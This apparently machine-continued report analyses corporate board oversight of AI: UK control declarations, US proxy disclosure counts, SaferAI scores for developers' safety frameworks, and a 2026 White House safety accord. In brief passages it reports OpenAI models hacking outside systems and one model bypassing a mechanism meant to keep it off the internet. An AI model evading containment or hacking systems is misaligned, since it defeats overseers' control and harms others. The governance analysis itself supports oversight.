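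The Code isn't legislation, unlike the EU rules that require managers to take cybersecurity training, and a company may depart from a provision if it explains why. A director who makes a careless declaration is more likely to face angry investors than to be taken to court. *Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a similar gap between duty and enforcement in common-law countries, including the UK. It argues that directors' duty to act in the company's best interests is flexible enough to cover decisions about AI, but that courts rarely have occasion to enforce it.

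An AI agent could be a material control. The Financial Reporting Council, which publishes the Code, leaves each board to decide which controls are material. The Council's guidance mentions controls over fraud and new technologies such as AI. The accounts-payable agent, for example, has taken over a check that kept the company from paying for goods it never received. If errors in these payments could seriously damage the business or its accounts, the directors would have to declare whether that check worked.

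Directors would find it easier to make such a declaration about the payment cap or the phone call to suppliers than about the agent itself, because both are easier to test. The declaration might therefore encourage boards to put their most important controls outside the agent, as Nadella and Singapore's IMDA recommend.

The declaration describes the controls on a single date. A declaration about 31 December would still be accurate when shareholders read it in March, even if a supplier had updated the model on 2 January. The Code also does not require an outside auditor to check the declaration, so a board could base it on a form the finance department filled in.

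Directors who must publicly admit control failures have a reason to find and fix them before the year ends. They also have a reason to classify fewer controls as material, because the board need not report failures in the others.

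## What companies and AI developers disclose about board oversight

British boards will soon have to declare whether their most important controls worked. American listed companies must describe how their boards oversee risk, and they do so in the proxy statement that shareholders receive before voting on directors. No federal rule requires them to discuss AI in particular, so a shareholder who wants to know whether the audit committee questioned the accounts-payable agent depends on what the company chooses to publish.

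### Why the counts differ

Several organisations have counted how many companies disclose board oversight of AI, and their results range from under 2% to more than half. The largest count, ISS's *Mind the Governance Gap* (2026), covers 3,048 American companies. ISS advises investors on how to vote. *US AI Oversight Through Three Lenses*, by Wenger for the rival adviser Glass Lewis, covers the 2025 proxy statements of the S&P 100, a group of very large companies. *AI Governance Appears on Corporate Radar*, by Nikitas, reports an earlier count of the S&P 500.

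*Cyber and AI oversight disclosures*, from the accounting firm EY, covers 80 of the 100 largest American companies by revenue. EY's *Seven questions boards should ask after the 2026 proxy season* (2026) covers the S&P 500.

| Source | Companies | Period | What the company disclosed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nikitas | S&P 500 | September 2022 to September 2023 | The board or a committee explicitly oversees AI | 1.6% |
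| Nikitas | S&P 500 | September 2022 to September 2023 | Any sign of oversight, including one director with AI expertise | 15% |
| Wenger | S&P 100 | 2025 | The board or a committee oversees AI | 54% |
| Wenger | S&P 100 | 2025 | An AI policy | 45% |
| EY | 80 of the Fortune 100 | To July 2025 | AI is among the risks the board oversees | 48% |
| EY | 80 of the Fortune 100 | To July 2025 | At least one committee is responsible for AI | 40% |
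| EY | 80 of the Fortune 100 | To July 2025 | How often management reports to directors on AI | 9% |
| ISS | 3,048 US companies | January 2026 | The board oversees AI | 8% |
| ISS | 3,048 US companies | January 2026 | An AI policy | 9% |
| ISS | 3,048 US companies | January 2026 | At least one director with AI skills | 16% |
| EY | S&P 500 | To July 2026 | At least one director with AI experience | 37% |

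Company size explains much of the gap between Wenger's 54% and ISS's 8%. If the 245 companies that ISS found disclosing board oversight included all 54 that Wenger found, only 191 of the other 2,948 companies in ISS's sample, or about 6%, would have disclosed it. Size also helps explain the gap between EY's and ISS's figures for AI-skilled directors. EY's 37% is about 185 companies in the S&P 500. If the 481 companies that ISS found with such a director included all 185, about 12% of the smaller companies in its sample would have one.

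The definition of oversight affects the figures just as much. Nikitas counted a company as overseeing AI if at least one director had AI expertise, and a director could qualify by sitting on the board of another AI company. Under that definition, 15% of companies oversaw AI, over nine times the share that explicitly made the board or a committee responsible. Of the 80 companies covered by all three of EY's 2025 figures, about 38 mentioned AI when describing how the board oversees risk, 32 named a committee, and only 7 said anything about how often that committee hears from management.

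Counting companies rather than directors also makes AI expertise sound more common. In EY's 2026 count, 37% of S&P 500 companies mentioned a director's experience with AI, up from 11% four years earlier, but only 5% of directors had such experience. Assuming a typical board of 11, that is an average of about one and a half experienced directors at each company that has any.

Some of the growth in reported AI experience may come from companies revising directors' biographies rather than appointing new directors. EY found in 2025 that most companies that added AI experience to directors' biographies did so for sitting directors. The experience ranged from developing AI software to earning a certificate in AI ethics, and these backgrounds would help a committee read a test report to very different degrees. Shapira and Nili found the same pattern among cybersecurity experts.

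### What three proxy statements report

Wenger quotes from the 2025 proxy statements of Meta, Citigroup and Lockheed Martin, showing what companies that count as disclosing oversight tell shareholders.

Meta's Privacy and Product Compliance Committee oversees product compliance, including "artificial intelligence development and implementation, and related risk exposures". Shareholders can tell from this which committee is responsible, but not whether it has ever discussed a particular AI system. Wenger notes that Meta disclosed neither its directors' skills nor any continuing education for them.

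Citigroup's Technology Committee reviews trends that may affect the bank's strategy, including AI. It also reviews "information from management" about the bank's policies, practices and standards for generative AI. It is unclear from this wording whether the committee also hears from anyone who might disagree with management. Citigroup named no director with AI expertise, but said directors receive AI training.

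Lockheed Martin, which makes weapons and aircraft, disclosed the most, and Wenger calls its disclosure exceptional. The full board has primary responsibility for AI, and three committees handle parts of it. One regularly assesses AI in the company's classified programmes. Another oversees a sustainability plan that includes training AI developers in ethical principles. The audit committee has talked with senior leaders and specialists about the use of AI in finance, accounting and auditing, which would include an accounts-payable agent.

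The passages Wenger quotes describe responsibilities and topics, but none reports a decision, a refusal, a condition or a test result. Even the sentence about Lockheed Martin's audit committee could describe either an hour of hard questioning or a short slide presentation.

A more informative statement about accounts payable might read: "The audit committee considered nine agents that can make payments. It approved five, lowered the spending cap on three, and refused one that paid forged invoices in a test." Shareholders could compare those numbers with next year's, and a committee that had done no work would find this statement harder to write than a vaguer one. The numbers would not prove that the committee had chosen well, because managers could add weak proposals for it to refuse.

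Companies have some good reasons not to publish such a sentence. A fraudster who knows that payments below $25,000 need no human approval will ask for $24,000. Competitors might learn what the company is automating, and a shareholder's lawyer might ask why the committee approved the other eight. But these reasons apply mainly to details. A company could publish how many proposals its committee changed without revealing any caps.

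The statements are also from 2025 and mostly describe what boards did in 2024, when few companies let AI agents make payments. Later statements may cover agents in more detail. EY's review of the 2026 season found that more companies cited directors' experience, though this still describes only who sits on the board.

A company can have a committee that oversees AI without having published any rules for it to enforce. In Wenger's sample, 28% of companies disclosed both board oversight and an AI policy. Among companies that disclosed oversight, 52% also disclosed a policy, compared with 37% of companies that didn't disclose oversight. The difference would probably be larger if boards that took on responsibility for AI usually began by asking for a policy and telling shareholders about it.

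### What a company's silence can show

ISS concludes from its 9% figure that most companies are using AI in a "policy vacuum". But EY and ISACA found much higher figures, 98% and 38%, when they asked people about their own organisations. Many companies evidently have a policy that they haven't mentioned to shareholders.

When disclosure is voluntary, a company's silence is weak evidence that its board does not oversee AI. If half of all boards oversee AI, 16% of those boards disclose it, and no other board claims to, then 8% of companies disclose oversight, which is the share ISS found. Among the silent companies, 46% would still have a board that oversees AI, so an investor who initially put the chance at 50% should barely lower that estimate after finding nothing in the proxy statement.

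If 99% of the boards that oversee AI disclosed it, the chance that a silent company's board oversees AI would be only about 1%. Cybersecurity disclosure is now close to that level. In EY's 2025 review, 99% of the 80 companies gave some indication of how often management reports to directors on cybersecurity, compared with 9% for AI. The cybersecurity share was 44% in 2019 and 77% in 2023. It was already rising before the SEC's 2023 rule required companies to describe how their boards oversee cyber risk, but the rule probably explains why hardly any company now omits this information.

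Required disclosure can still be vague. Only 60% of the companies said that directors heard about cybersecurity at least once a year or once a quarter. The others used words such as "regularly" or "periodically", which could describe almost any schedule. The share that said they prepared for attacks with simulations or similar exercises rose from 13% in 2023 to 58%, but shareholders can't tell from this whether the companies passed.

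Companies warn about AI much more often than they describe how directors oversee it. EY found that 89% of the 80 companies listed AI among the risks in their annual reports, up from 69% a year earlier, and 36% gave it a separate section. Lawyers have reason to favour these warnings, because a company that has told investors about a risk is harder to sue for hiding it. Describing a committee's work offers less protection and gives plaintiffs claims they can check. The gap between 89% and 9% may therefore reflect legal advice as much as neglect by boards.

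Committees that stop dangerous agents seldom publicise it, so a lack of reported refusals is the least informative omission of all. Counts of disclosures can't distinguish these committees from ones that never refuse anything.

### What investors have asked for

In Glass Lewis's surveys, 65% of American investors thought every company should clearly disclose how its board oversees AI, 46% wanted the full board or a committee to be responsible for that oversight, and 49% wanted the responsibility written into a committee's charter or a similar document. A duty written into a charter is harder for directors to drop when their agenda is full. According to EY, companies most often assign AI oversight to the audit committee, but other committees are more likely to have AI in their charters.

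The SEC's Investor Advisory Committee has recommended that companies define what they mean by AI, disclose how their boards oversee its use, and report its material effects on their operations and customers. Companies don't have to follow these recommendations. A common definition of AI would make counts such as those of ISS and EY easier to compare.

A company could satisfy nearly all of these requests by naming a committee and describing its remit, but the investors EY interviewed seem to want more. EY spoke to the people responsible for voting and engagement at 19 institutional investors, which together manage $45 trillion, and reports that they want a clearer view of how boards carry out their oversight. Some investors now use AI to compare companies' filings, and one told EY that "there is no hiding in the footnotes anymore". AI may find a warning in small print, but it can't find a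 test result that the company never published, just as a director's chatbot can't find one that management left out of a board paper.

Investors have few ways to insist on an answer. They can submit a proposal for a shareholder vote, and nine of the 29 technology-related proposals in 2025 dealt explicitly with how companies use AI. Several AI-related proposals reached Meta's ballot, including one asking for a report on deepfakes and child exploitation. Wenger writes that some had strong support from outside shareholders, but that the results hid this because some Meta shares carry extra votes. If a founder with 60% of the votes opposes a proposal, and shareholders with three-quarters of the remaining votes support it, the result is 30% in favour.

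Lockheed Martin had no AI-related proposals on its ballot, and Wenger suggests that its thorough disclosure may have satisfied shareholders in advance. Campaigners may also care more about Meta, whose products billions of people use. ISS found that AI-related proposals are concentrated at large technology and e-commerce companies.

Shareholders can also vote against the directors responsible, but they seldom do. In 2026, chairs of audit, risk and technology committees at S&P 500 companies received 97% of the vote on average, so a committee that publishes nothing about its work on AI agents is unlikely to lose its chair. Shareholder proposals of all kinds have also become rarer. EY counted around 300 that went to a vote at those companies, 43% fewer than in 2024.

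An investor who gets a meeting with the company could ask how many agents can spend money without human approval, when the committee last changed or refused a proposal for an agent, and who ran the test the committee relied on. The committee's remit doesn't contain these answers. A chair who knows them can give them in a few minutes without revealing anything that would help a fraudster.

### What AI developers' safety frameworks commit them to

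The companies that build the most advanced models disclose safety frameworks, which are policies for identifying and controlling catastrophic risks such as help with biological weapons or the loss of control over an AI system. They promised to publish these frameworks at a summit in Seoul in 2024. A board that approves an AI agent built on one of these models relies partly on decisions the developer made under its framework.

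*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study for SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each criterion, a framework received 0% if it did not mention the practice, 50% if it covered it moderately well but with important gaps, and 100% if it met the highest standard. Tentative wording such as "we may consider" scored lower than "we will". The final score is a weighted average across four areas that count equally: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governance.

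Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Cohere scored lowest, at 8%, and the median was 18%. These scores are low, but the standard is deliberately demanding, and a score doesn't measure the share of its risks that a company controls. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54% overall and 75% on governance, where the median was 20%. Most developers could therefore improve their governance a great deal by adopting commitments that competitors have already made.

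The study's scores are based on documents, so a developer with careful directors would score badly if its framework was brief, and a developer could score well on detailed promises that it breaks. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without publishing the evaluation results its framework had promised. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, which came third overall. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish their reasoning for every score, so readers can check whether the scoring was generous.

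Some of the scores are based on documents that have since been replaced. The study used the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026. At the time of the study, all twelve developers scored zero on whether they promise to let outside evaluators report without interference. Anthropic's later agreement with METR, which rules out a veto, goes some way towards such a promise.

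### What developers' boards can do

Stelling and colleagues count OpenAI, Naver and Anthropic as the three developers with a board-level risk committee, but they also report that Anthropic had no designated risk committee. They gave Anthropic partial credit because its full board approves the safety policy and receives reports on models. The other nine developers scored 10% or less.

The three differ in how much power their frameworks give directors and how much information.

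| Developer | Board-level risk committee | Reporting to senior management and the board | Executive risk officer | Internal audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 90% | 75% | 0% | 0% |
| Naver | 90% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 75% | 75% | 25% |

At OpenAI, staff compile test results into a report on what a model can do, and a second report covers the planned safeguards. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews both reports and makes recommendations to the company's leaders, who can also decide without the group. The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports and review decisions, and the board "may reverse a decision and/or mandate a revised course of action".

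On paper, this power to reverse a decision lets the committee stop a release, but it does not require the company to wait for the committee before launching. If the committee first hears about a model on launch day, stopping the release would mean withdrawing a product that customers have begun to use. Directors would probably find that much harder than postponing a launch by a month for another test.

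The committee must also learn about important warnings. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a September 2026 New York Times report that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Basu doesn't say whether those warnings reached the board. If they didn't, the board's power to overrule the executives was of no use, much as the Post Office's directors could not act on legal advice they never saw.

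Naver, a South Korean internet company, gives its board or risk management committee the final decision. Its directors therefore have more authority than OpenAI's, who intervene only when necessary. Yet Naver scored just 10% for reporting to senior management and the board. Its directors have what Aghion and Tirole call formal authority, but no documented way of becoming informed enough to use it.

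At Anthropic, by contrast, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether to train or release a model, and shared their decisions with the board. Before a release, the decision, the safeguards report and any internal or outside feedback also went to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the board that Anthropic consults on changes to its policy. The directors and trustees could learn a lot from those documents, but the study does not describe any power for either group to refuse a particular release.

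The policy did give directors one source of information independent of the people making the decision. Anthropic's staff could report breaches of the policy anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and Anthropic promised a way to take complaints about that officer's conduct to a director. Anthropic also promised roughly annual reviews by an outside party, but limited them to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Such a review would show whether staff had written the report on safeguards, but not whether the safeguards worked.

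Directors who want to hold executives to a framework also need it to be specific. Most frameworks describe how the company decides whether to release a model, but few contain a firm promise to stop. OpenAI committed to halting further development at its highest capability level if its safeguards were inadequate. xAI wrote that it "may" temporarily shut a system down. OpenAI and Anthropic both allowed themselves to consider competitors' behaviour. Anthropic, for instance, might lower its required safeguards if a rival had already released something equally dangerous without those safeguards. A framework with such terms could permit a release that a director opposed.

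No developer in the study specified a measurable limit for its safeguards against misuse, such as the maximum share of attempts to bypass them that may succeed. Without such a limit, a developer's board has to judge whether a risk is "severe" or a safeguard "sufficient", and it will usually rely on the executives' interpretation. The accounts-payable committee has an easier task because it can write the spending cap and stopping conditions into the mandate.

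### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, six developers agreed to give their boards a formal role in AI safety. Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Donald Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of controls.

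The accord set no deadlines, but the companies agreed on some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists these deadlines from a White House statement. By the meeting, SpaceX had replaced xAI on the list of companies.

| Layer | Its job | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment, and keep them from hacking other systems | Timetable by 31 December 2026; minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
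| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that staff fix any problems | 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hired by 31 December 2026; no date for finishing the work |
| Independent board committee | Oversee the teams, receive their reports and the auditors', and ensure that problems are fixed | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

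This resembles the arrangement the Three Lines Model recommends for any company, with an outside auditor added. For several signatories, it would differ considerably from their published frameworks. Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI, Meta and Nvidia 0% for internal audit, Google DeepMind and xAI 10%, and Anthropic 25%. OpenAI was the only one of the six with a clear board-level risk committee. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, notes that the companies already follow several of the recommended practices, though the controls don't always work. One OpenAI model bypassed a mechanism meant to keep it off the internet.

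Zuckerberg said that boards would independently review the auditors' reports, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). If that means the auditor reports directly to the committee, directors will no longer depend entirely on executives for information about a model. They could compare the auditor's account with the internal team's and ask about any differences, as Goldman thought a novice needed to be able to do. They would gain much less if executives chose the auditor, decided what it could examine and edited its report before directors saw it.

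The deadlines suggest that boards will have little evidence to discuss at their first meetings. A developer that hires its auditor on 31 December and convenes its committee on 31 January gives the auditor a month. The minimum standards for controls are due on the day of the meeting, so the auditor might not know what standard to apply for most of that month. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the committee is meeting to review the company's compliance with the accord. Directors could do that by confirming that the company has hired an auditor and formed a team, without learning anything about how its models behave.

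Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing it. Trump also told reporters that it was very hard for an outsider to get into such complex models. If so, the external auditors will struggle to assess them, and directors who rely on those auditors will have the same problem as the audit committee with its accounts-payable agent.

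Amodei and Zuckerberg both called the accord a start, and its text says that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, praised the companies for accepting responsibility, but Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. The accord could matter even without enforcement if it leads six companies to create committees that later laws can give duties to, but it will matter less if people use the committees to argue that no law is necessary.

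### Who can stop a release

None of the four layers, as Mascellino and Deutscher describe them, includes a power to stop a release. The board committee oversees, receives reports and ensures that the company fixes problems. The four layers don't settle whether that last duty implies a power to stop a release. Arguably it does, since a committee can't ensure that a fault is fixed if executives may release the model anyway, but an executive could reply that the company will fix the fault after the launch.

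A company's board has final authority over its executives and can tell them to delay a model without a White House accord. A board committee has only the powers that the full board gives it, so each company will decide in the committee's charter whether its directors can hold back a model or only report their concerns to the full board, which may include the chief executive. At Meta, Zuckerberg is both chief executive and controlling shareholder, so at the next election he could vote out independent directors who blocked an important launch.

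OpenAI's framework goes further than the accord because it allows the board to reverse a decision. The other signatories could match it by adopting a similar clause. They could go further by barring any model from leaving the company until the committee has received the auditor's report and had a fixed time, perhaps two weeks, to object. Executives could then proceed only if the directors had not objected, whereas at present the directors may have to act quickly to stop something already under way.

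Such a rule would put a developer at a disadvantage when competitors release new models every few weeks, and Aghion and Tirole's model predicts that urgency will make directors more likely to approve whatever executives recommend. A developer could reduce the disadvantage by applying the rule only to models that cross a capability threshold or gain a new power, such as unsupervised internet access. Small updates would go ahead under standing limits, as they would for the accounts-payable agent.

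Customers would benefit most if developers also published what their committees did. The four layers, as Mascellino describes them, require reports to directors but not to the public. A customer's audit committee could learn from a sentence such as "The committee delayed one release by three weeks after the auditor found that the model could bypass its monitoring." Until developers publish such details, customers will know that a committee exists but little about what it has decided.
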